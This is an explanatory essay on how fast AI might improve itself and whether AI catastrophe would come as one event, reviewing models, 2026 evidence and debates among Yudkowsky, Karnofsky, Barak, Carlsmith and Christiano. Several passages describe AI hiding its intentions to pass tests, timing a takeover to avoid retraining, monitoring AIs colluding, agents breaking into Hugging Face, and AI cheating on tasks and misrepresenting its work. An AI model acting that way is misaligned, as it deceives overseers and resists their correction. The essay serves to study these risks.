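Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. People supply nearly all the optimization power at first, but the system can supply more as it becomes more capable, until it contributes more than they do. If its contribution is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

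Both sides can accept Bostrom's relation because it leaves open how recalcitrance changes. A gradualist expects recalcitrance to rise steeply, while Bostrom thought it might well be low around the human level, though he had no measurements to settle the matter.

### When improvements come faster and faster

Eth and Davidson replaced Bostrom's terms with quantities we can at least try to estimate. They suppose that AI does all research on AI software, including algorithms, training methods and data, while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

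They begin with a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs. The next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The one after that takes eighteen, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The AIs need a month and a half for the second and just over a month for the third. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and if the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

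Ideas get harder to find in both a fast and a slow takeoff. The speed depends on whether each doubling of software takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before.

The general model depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If *S* is the level of software and *R* is the total research, *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*. To double *S*, the AIs must therefore increase *R* by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the previous one. But the AIs also do research twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, because their output is proportional to *S*. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last one, is

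2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 1, the research needed doubles along with the workforce, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

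| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 months |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 85 years |

Small differences in *r* have enormous effects after several rounds, but the first few doublings can be quick even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson find that if *r* is 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this is perhaps similar to the current rate of AI progress, including gains from better and more plentiful hardware. This improvement would come when AI could already do all the research, so the first year could be alarming even if progress later slowed.

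### How large is r?

Nobody can measure *r* directly for a process that hasn't happened, so researchers estimate it from human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. The research group Epoch did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

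Epoch's figures measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson raised the estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly to allow for new abilities, then halved it because their scenario keeps the hardware fixed. The resulting range, 0.5 to 2, is consistent with progress either fizzling out or exploding. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

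Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the data behind them are poor. AI companies have bought more computing power while hiring more people, so some of the improvement attributed to researchers may have come from the extra hardware. Headcounts also don't measure changes in researchers' skill.

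In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review studies that disagree widely about the rate of software progress. For their own calculation, they assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so *r* is 1. But one of the studies they review puts the efficiency gain at tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). Another, covering only the first stage of training, found gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make *r* about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

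Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for such uncertainty by running a simulation many times with different values. They imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900. Progress would not become 900 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for experiments. They guessed that software progress would initially speed up between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The simulation gave these probabilities:

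| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to ChatGPT. A similar leap from systems equal to the best human researchers would probably produce AI well beyond human ability in many fields. Still, the forecast is much slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take minutes or days. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say guesswork heavily influences the results.

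### Diminishing returns

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above people as people are above mice. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow very fast for a while and then level off. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster, a famous model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

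He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as it had at the start. Thorstad doubts that AI systems doing research would escape this problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject, not from who studies it.

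He is probably right about that, but the chip figures show that diminishing returns alone don't prevent an explosion. In 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while the research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Chip makers got about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of research, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. Forethought reports similar estimates for hardware, between 5 and 7, though it warns that they may be too high. Although chips became far harder to improve, progress would still have accelerated if better chips had supplied all the labour needed to design and make the next ones. Instead, people had to do most of the work, and their number grew slowly, so progress didn't accelerate.

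The drug figures are much stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion. Spending forty times as much on each new drug would be ruinous, because drugs can't do the research needed to develop more drugs. AI software has improved more like chips than like medicine, but nobody knows how long that will last.

Thorstad adds that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes serious over many rounds of self-improvement. In the model, a growing workforce can outweigh the decline while *r* stays above 1. But *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. No algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert, for example. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated research systems would still have room to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They make *r* fall as software approaches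 the limit. On their median assumptions, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

So even if Thorstad is right that AI won't go as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, a takeoff could still happen within a year. His argument works best against Bostrom's model in which intelligence approaches infinity, and is much weaker against a burst of progress that ends after a thousandfold improvement.

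### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Work can also speed up only so much if one necessary part of it stays slow. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the processes can become faster and the rest can't. The algorithm can run at most ten times as fast, however fast those nine tenths become. If AI did 90% of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would speed up no more than tenfold.

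Slow tasks that AI can't yet do limit an explosion, but takeoff may still be very fast, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one. People could also move to those tasks once AI had taken over the others, and AI might later learn to do some of them. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

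**Computing power** may be the hardest bottleneck to avoid. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers might have to wait for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

The main uncertainty is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Some ideas seem to work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a company lacks the computing power to use them. In that case, automated research on fixed hardware would soon stop making progress.

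On the other hand, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, catch more bugs before each run and stop failing runs early. And companies may have found ideas suited to large computers because they were buying large computers. With fixed hardware, they would have had more reason to look for other ideas.

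Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. Companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding, where the model can make as many attempts as needed. AI research has many problems like this, but biology has fewer because checking an answer usually requires an experiment.

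**Training time** limits self-improvement in a different way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that AI can't approach infinite ability at a definite date unless the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as good as the AI before it, the second four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and the fourth sixteen times as good as the third. AI would become 1,024 times better in a year, but its ability would be finite on every date. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months.

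Large training runs now take three months or more, so Ord's result is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since it still allows a thousandfold gain in a year. Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, or use better algorithms to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company with a thirtyfold gain in efficiency could make training three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

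Ord also points out that these models mostly describe an increase in the amount of AI labour, as AI becomes cheaper to run, rather than an increase in its intelligence. He thinks they may therefore underestimate what could happen, since AI could also work on making its successors cleverer.

### Physical experiments and the "fast-takeoff dilemma"

A superintelligence that wanted to invent new medicines or weapons would probably have to run physical experiments. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to study how much intelligence can speed up this kind of work. Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, imagines an AI that tests one hypothesis at a time. He defines its intelligence, *β*, as the chance that it goes straight to the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one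 at random. If a share *s* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, its chance of picking a useful one is

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *s*

If half the hypotheses are useful, an AI whose *β* is 0.9 has a 95% chance of picking a useful one, and an AI whose *β* is 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the first progresses only 1.7 times as fast. If 1% are useful, the first progresses about 8.3 times as fast. It can never progress more than nine times as fast, because that is the ratio of their intelligence.

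Luuk describes a fast-takeoff dilemma in which greater intelligence gives a large speed-up only when most hypotheses are useless, and even then each test takes as long as before. In his simulation, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. An AI that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical world and 9.4 in the digital one.

The limit comes largely from his assumptions that the AI can't run several tests at once, invent a quicker test or learn more from a result than a less intelligent AI would. Good scientists do all these things. His claim that no amount of intelligence can remove every delay is still convincing, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

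The dilemma also applies much less to AI research than to biology. Luuk recognizes that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, and most AI research is digital. Its closest equivalent to slow physical tests is long training runs. His argument therefore applies more to what a superintelligence could do in its first few months than to how quickly people or AI systems could create one.

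### Why would one project outrun the world?

In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, Hanson raised his best-known objection by asking how one small project could become better at innovation than everyone else combined. The rest of the world is also trying hard to innovate, and it has its own feedback loops. Better tools help people make better tools in every industry, yet this has not let one small team overtake the world. Hanson regards intelligence as an average of many different abilities, so he expects improvement to come from many separate innovations instead of one brilliant discovery.

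This objection is weaker than it was in 2014 because the leading AI projects are no longer small. If a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, it would have far more research labour than the rest of the AI industry has now, and it wouldn't need a secret insight into the nature of intelligence. It could also keep its best system for its own research while rivals used older ones.

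But rivals also have enormous computers, and several might reach the same stage within months of one another. How much the leader gained from those months would depend on *r*. Suppose two companies follow the same path, the first doubling takes a month, and the leader starts three months early. If *r* is 0.5, the leader's software will be four times as good as the rival's when the rival starts. If *r* is 1, it will be eight times as good, and if *r* is 2, more than sixty times. With a high *r*, a modest lead could produce the sort of dominance Hanson found implausible, unless the rival copied or stole the leader's work.

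A leader with sixty times better AI software would still need other companies to make its chips and generate its electricity, and Hanson's point about many separate innovations applies strongly to those industries. He has good reasons to doubt a local explosion, but they are not reasons to expect AI as a whole to improve slowly, since they don't rule out a dozen companies improving their systems rapidly together.

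### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

The models above mostly describe a time when AI does all the research, whereas the evidence from 2026 is about AI that does some of it. Much of that evidence comes from companies describing their own work.

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead, with people providing only high-level supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026, about 1% in March and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

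The two reports can both be true. If AI did 26% of the work and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the total would be about 1.35 times what people produced alone (1 ÷ 0.74). For the total to double, AI would have to do half the work. This estimate is rough, because Claude also helps people with the work they lead, and the tasks it leads may be worth more or less than the others.

Other company figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, compared with a few percent in January 2025, and that its engineers add about eight times as many lines of code a day as they did in 2024. But more code may not mean more progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That measures how much computing power the company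 devotes to this work, and a company may devote a lot to something before it knows how useful the results are.

Anthropic also has some evidence about research judgment, from comparing its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next. Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the researchers about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But they note that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

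Two studies that Cunningham and colleagues review have contrasting results. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research and identifies weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to show how often AI fails, but they count against the view that it lacks only research taste.

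Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone could keep the pace rising without more people or computing power. They measure AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On their assumptions, progress would be self-sustaining only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

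Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefits to programmers were still doubtful. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would require a total gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

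The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would average only about 4% a point. The latest points may also have helped research much more than the first ones, which an average over all 16 would hide.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that *r* is 1. If algorithms really improve tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold estimate would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the figures from METR's survey would not. The conclusion is reasonable given the evidence, but choosing different published estimates could reverse it.

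Chan and colleagues also write that AI has not reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it. They cite another paper for this judgment, so it isn't a second measurement. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. People at AI companies know more than outsiders about how their systems perform, but they also have a commercial interest in making them seem powerful. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argues that full automation of AI research within a few years is a serious possibility.

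*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the turning point where the feedback from AI improving AI becomes strong enough to amplify itself. That need not happen at any particular level of intelligence, so human-level ability may not be the right thing to watch for. AI with serious weaknesses might reach that point if it were very good at the parts of research that matter most, while an AI equal to a human researcher in every way might not if it were expensive to run and had too few computers for its experiments. The paper also notes that existing tests don't measure how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later research.

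Rapid self-improvement could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might become much better at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, without improving as much at messier work. The gains could run out quickly. For example, if a program already uses computer chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, better use of the chips can at most double its speed. But a system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a learning algorithm that picked up other skills much more easily.

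Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records whether effective computing power (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median forecaster gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. That could happen without any acceleration, if the AI took as long to build its successor as people would have.

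## Does the danger come as a single event?

There may well come a moment when somebody first runs an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Many people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly conclude that everything depends on that moment. But speed alone doesn't produce such a moment, and one could also come in a slow takeoff.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his fullest list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says he thinks people must succeed at building a safe superintelligence on the "first critical try". Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. People can experiment freely only below that level, so they must rely on methods tested on weaker systems still working on the first one above it. He believes they could learn to build a safe superintelligence if they had a hundred years and could start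 again after every failure, as scientists usually can.

He doubts that they will. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacks, so a fault may be absent at first, or return after developers think they have removed it. Yudkowsky suggests a rough way to guess how many faults will appear late. An AI needs a lot of ability to deliberately look better behaved than it is. If that fault is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of a superintelligence's faults will appear later. METR's list of incidents shows that some deception has already appeared, but one example is a poor basis for estimating when other faults will appear.

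There could also be several critical tries. Yudkowsky expected about five other developers to be able to build an equally dangerous AI within two years of the leader. He argued that the leader would have to use a safe AI to stop them, so his advice focused on one project at one time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt instead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that critical tries are very common. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would die if someone had poisoned it, and couldn't learn from the mistake. They drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

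A failure that can't be undone is more harmful, but that doesn't make it likely. Its likelihood depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems.

### What earlier tests can miss

Karnofsky wishes AI safety were like car safety. Companies crash test cars and drive new models on quiet roads, and any fault they still miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he explains why tests of AI may be less informative.

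He names one difficulty after King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they really think of him only afterward. While Lear held power, a disloyal daughter had as much reason to flatter him as a loyal one, so he couldn't use flattery to tell them apart. Developers have similar power over AI systems, because they decide which ones to change, switch off or release. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it could take over, and nobody can safely test what it would do then.

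Karnofsky also compares AI safety research to studying human medicine using only lab mice. When he wrote, few AI systems could deceive people in the ways that worried him, so researchers had little to study. He expected this shortage to be temporary, and it has already eased. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave investigators thousands of messages to read. But Karnofsky feared that once such systems existed, companies would copy and improve them too quickly for researchers to keep up.

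A slow takeoff helps much more with the lab mice problem than with the King Lear problem. Over ten years of gradual progress, researchers could examine increasingly human-like systems, but they still wouldn't have observed an AI that could take over and knew it could.

How much they could learn about such an AI depends on how well it hides its intentions. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new AI would take over if it could, and it then passes 200 independent tests that a loyal AI would always pass. If a disloyal AI would never fail a test, they learn nothing from the results and the chance is still 20%. If it had a 1% chance of failing each test, it would pass all 200 only 13% of the time, so the chance that the new AI is disloyal falls to about 3%. If it had only a 0.1% chance of failing each test, that figure falls to about 17%.

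If developers retrained an AI whenever they caught it deceiving them, they would see fewer incidents whether it had become more honest or had learned not to get caught. Karnofsky gives the example of Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had skillfully concealed his drug use.

### Does gradual progress give people more chances?

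The writer Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk, argued that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one shot at making it safe. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compared the problem to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. People already have spacecraft and much useful knowledge, but they would still get only one real attempt, because missing would be fatal.

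Harms also denies that the argument requires an intelligence explosion. The book's main story is about an AI that can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. Harms thinks slow progress would help and supports policies to bring it about. But recovering from a failure to control a weak AI doesn't give anyone experience of controlling one that could defeat humanity.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. Yudkowsky distinguishes the period when people can learn from their failures from the period when failure kills them, and writes that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." He and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a good dictator of a country by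 making him the mock dictator of a town. The people in the town are watching Bob and can still beat him up, whereas as dictator of the country he would command the army.

Barak answers that there will be many Bobs. AI systems already do short tasks, later ones will do the work of junior and then senior staff, and eventually one might run a real town and then a province. People would learn nothing from this only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak considers very unlikely. He expects failures to get larger over time, and thinks that if people lose control, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

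An example shows why the two men expect different outcomes from the same smooth progress. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over, if it tried, is 1% in the first year and rises to 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% over the next five. An AI that won't try until its chance is at least 90% behaves perfectly for five years and probably takes over in the sixth. An AI that tries in the third year will probably fail, which will give people a warning.

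An AI might have good reason to try early. Suppose its developer replaces or retrains it so often that it has only a 30% chance of surviving each year with its aims intact. Suppose also that an attempt would have a 20% chance of success in the third year and a 50% chance in the fourth. If the AI reaches the third year and waits for the fourth, its overall chance of success falls to 15% (30% × 50%), and waiting longer lowers it further. Frequent replacement could therefore produce the failed attempts that Barak expects.

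This changes if the AI would be equally happy for its successor to take over, since it would then lose nothing by being replaced. One of Barak's critics suggested that all disloyal AI systems might be allies in this way. Barak doubts that an AI would develop secret aims, care only about world domination and then lie in wait for the benefit of a later model. Nobody has good evidence about how an AI that could plan a takeover would regard its successors.

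Barak's post also mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest this. That is true, but climbers would have the same experience on every rung except the last. His better reason for optimism is that he expects the lower rungs to crack first, so people will notice that something is wrong.

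The incidents of 2026 support him on this, since OpenAI's agents didn't lie in wait. But the incidents also support his worry about missed warnings, because OpenAI's staff failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face even though they had seen unauthorized behaviour weeks earlier.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. One reply, in the discussion of *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, is that an AI which knows it can't take over may not try. This explains why good behaviour today is weak evidence about the future, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

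When Barak asked what evidence would change people's minds, one commenter said it would help if present models almost never lied in their written reasoning or deleted people's code. Another warned that researchers who try to push such failures to zero may mistake a falling number for progress. A review in Lawfare lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among three questions the book leaves open. That seems fair, since much of the dispute is about how many useful warnings people will get before then.

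In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get the first critical try right, but rejects the idea that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats these two claims as one. If Christiano is right, people should do most of the work in the years before the critical try.

### Which AI systems could take over?

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take over. Some involve many systems that never communicate, although people usually imagine the critical try as one AI deciding whether to take over.

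| Who could take over | What would lead to disaster | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI by itself | That AI tries | Keep each AI weak compared with the rest of the world |
| A group of AI systems working together | All of them try and coordinate | Rely less on AI to guard against AI, and limit secret communication |
| Many AI systems acting separately over a short time | They seek power at roughly the same time | Very hard, since they don't need to communicate |
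| Many AI systems acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another | Notice and correct each case before the next |

A fast takeoff by one project is the scenario most likely to produce an AI that could take over by itself. A slower takeoff may keep power spread widely enough to prevent this, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim for that. But people might then need AIs to guard against AI hackers and to supervise AI assistants whose work no person can understand. If those AIs joined the systems they were watching, people might be unable to stop them.

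People might not recognize the critical try, when a set of AI systems became powerful enough to defeat them. If the systems behaved well, nothing visible would happen. More capable systems would later create further critical tries. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for a visible event before taking precautions.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how a slow takeoff could end suddenly. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, so training may keep it. For years, such systems gain influence by being useful. Some fail badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people recover.

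Eventually, people depend on so many of these systems that they couldn't recover if a large number failed at once. An influence-seeking system then has less reason to behave well. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is already harder than usual. A few systems would fail, their failures would disrupt others, and frightened people would make things worse.

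Christiano also sees a danger in correcting small faults well. People may not agree to expensive precautions until a serious accident frightens them. If they stop every small failure from growing, they may never have a medium-sized one that prompts those precautions, and the next serious failure could be one they can't recover from.

### Catastrophes without an event

The first half of *What failure looks like*, where Christiano warns about AI that pursues whatever people can measure, describes a slower loss of control. Investors, for instance, would still own profitable companies and might try to use their money to improve the world. But their AI advisers would have become very good at making them feel influential, whether or not they were. Some countries might try to stop the process, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

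Such a future still has a point of no return, though people may not notice it. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, would oppose the attempt. People could gradually lose the ability to stop the process, with no particular day on which it became too late.

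Gradual loss of control doesn't have to be peaceful either. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, criticized Christiano's wording for suggesting that robot armies play no part. If people lose a political struggle with AI, they might still try to resist by force, so someone or something must control enough weapons to defeat them. Christiano's essay does mention generals whose automated forces ignore an order.

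Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this kind of scenario without assuming that AI systems deceive people, plan together or suddenly become much more capable. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, wages and other pay for work have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

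If AI did nearly all the work, institutions would lose much of this reason. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that didn't. People might stop training for careers they expected AI to take over, which would make employers even more eager to replace them. Companies that benefited could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion.

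Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a loss of relative influence, which people could suffer while getting richer, from a loss so severe that they couldn't afford food or land. The early stages may look pleasant. Suppose output grows by 10% a year while workers' share of it falls by three percentage points a year from 60%. Total wages rise by about 30% over the first ten years. After fifteen years they are still slightly higher than at the start, although workers' share has fallen to 15%. Five years later, wages reach zero. People might then live on investments or government payments, but they could no longer protect those payments by threatening to strike.

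*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this scenario to argue that much of the protection would have to come after companies release their systems, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Testing each AI before release wouldn't be enough, because every one could do exactly what its owner wanted.

Some of the disagreement about whether the danger comes as a single event stems from definitions. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes Ord, who defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Anyone who starts from that definition will look for such an event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until something triggers a collapse.

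Her accumulative catastrophe therefore still ends in an event, but preparing for that event would be a poor way to prevent the catastrophe. If termites have eaten most of a house's beams, a storm may knock it down. The owner would do better to get rid of the termites than to try to predict which storm it will be. Similarly, a society that had become fragile enough could collapse after a cyberattack, a bank failure or a disputed election, so preventing one of them would still leave it vulnerable to the others.

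In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the opposition that could slow or reverse it. People form movements, change laws and refuse to use things. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

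The objection is persuasive against the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but less so against the claim that it is a serious risk. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Neither side can show how strong these forces would be. If Jedlička is right, though, slow technical progress could produce an abrupt political crisis, so even gradualists should expect some sudden events.

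Takeoff speed still affects which of these dangers people should expect. Christiano's scenarios require time for AI to spread through the economy. He says that if takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar story of one powerful AI surprising its makers. The same failures could then happen inside a single laboratory.

### Where should people put their effort?

In 2017, Hanson argued that the main reason for society to work on AI risk so early was the possibility of a local explosion, in which one AI outgrows the rest of the world within months. Law, competition and politics might be unable to restrain such an AI, so safety would depend on its original design. Without such an explosion, he argued, people could leave each AI's owners to control it and deal with any wider problems once the systems existed.

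Hanson saw only one other important motive, a wish to keep the present generation in control of all future ones. He thought this would be very hard and wasn't obviously worth doing. Every generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, though it can usually save enough for a comfortable retirement. He would probably see much of gradual disempowerment the same way. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that retired people are safe only while somebody respects their property, and that AI might not need to respect it.

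Even someone who accepts most of Hanson's argument might give priority to preparing for a fast takeoff. If the takeoff is slow, later researchers will know more and can do much of the work. They may never get that chance in a fast one, so early work could matter most in the less likely case.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one research project this year. A project designed for a fast takeoff would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the takeoff is fast, and do nothing if it is slow. A project designed for a slow takeoff would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points if the takeoff is slow, because later work could replace it, and do nothing if it is fast. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the fast-takeoff project is better when

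2*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*)

The fast-takeoff project reduces the overall risk more when *p*, the probability of a fast takeoff, is above about 4.8% (0.1 ÷ 2.1). At 10%, it reduces the risk by 0.2 points and the slow-takeoff project by 0.09, even though a slow takeoff is nine times as likely. At 3%, the slow-takeoff project reduces the risk more, by about 0.1 points compared with 0.06.

These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to how much early work would achieve in the slow case.

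| Reduction in risk if the takeoff is slow | Probability above which the fast case deserves priority |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4.8% |
| 0.25 points | 11% |
| 0.5 points | 20% |
| 1 point | 33% |
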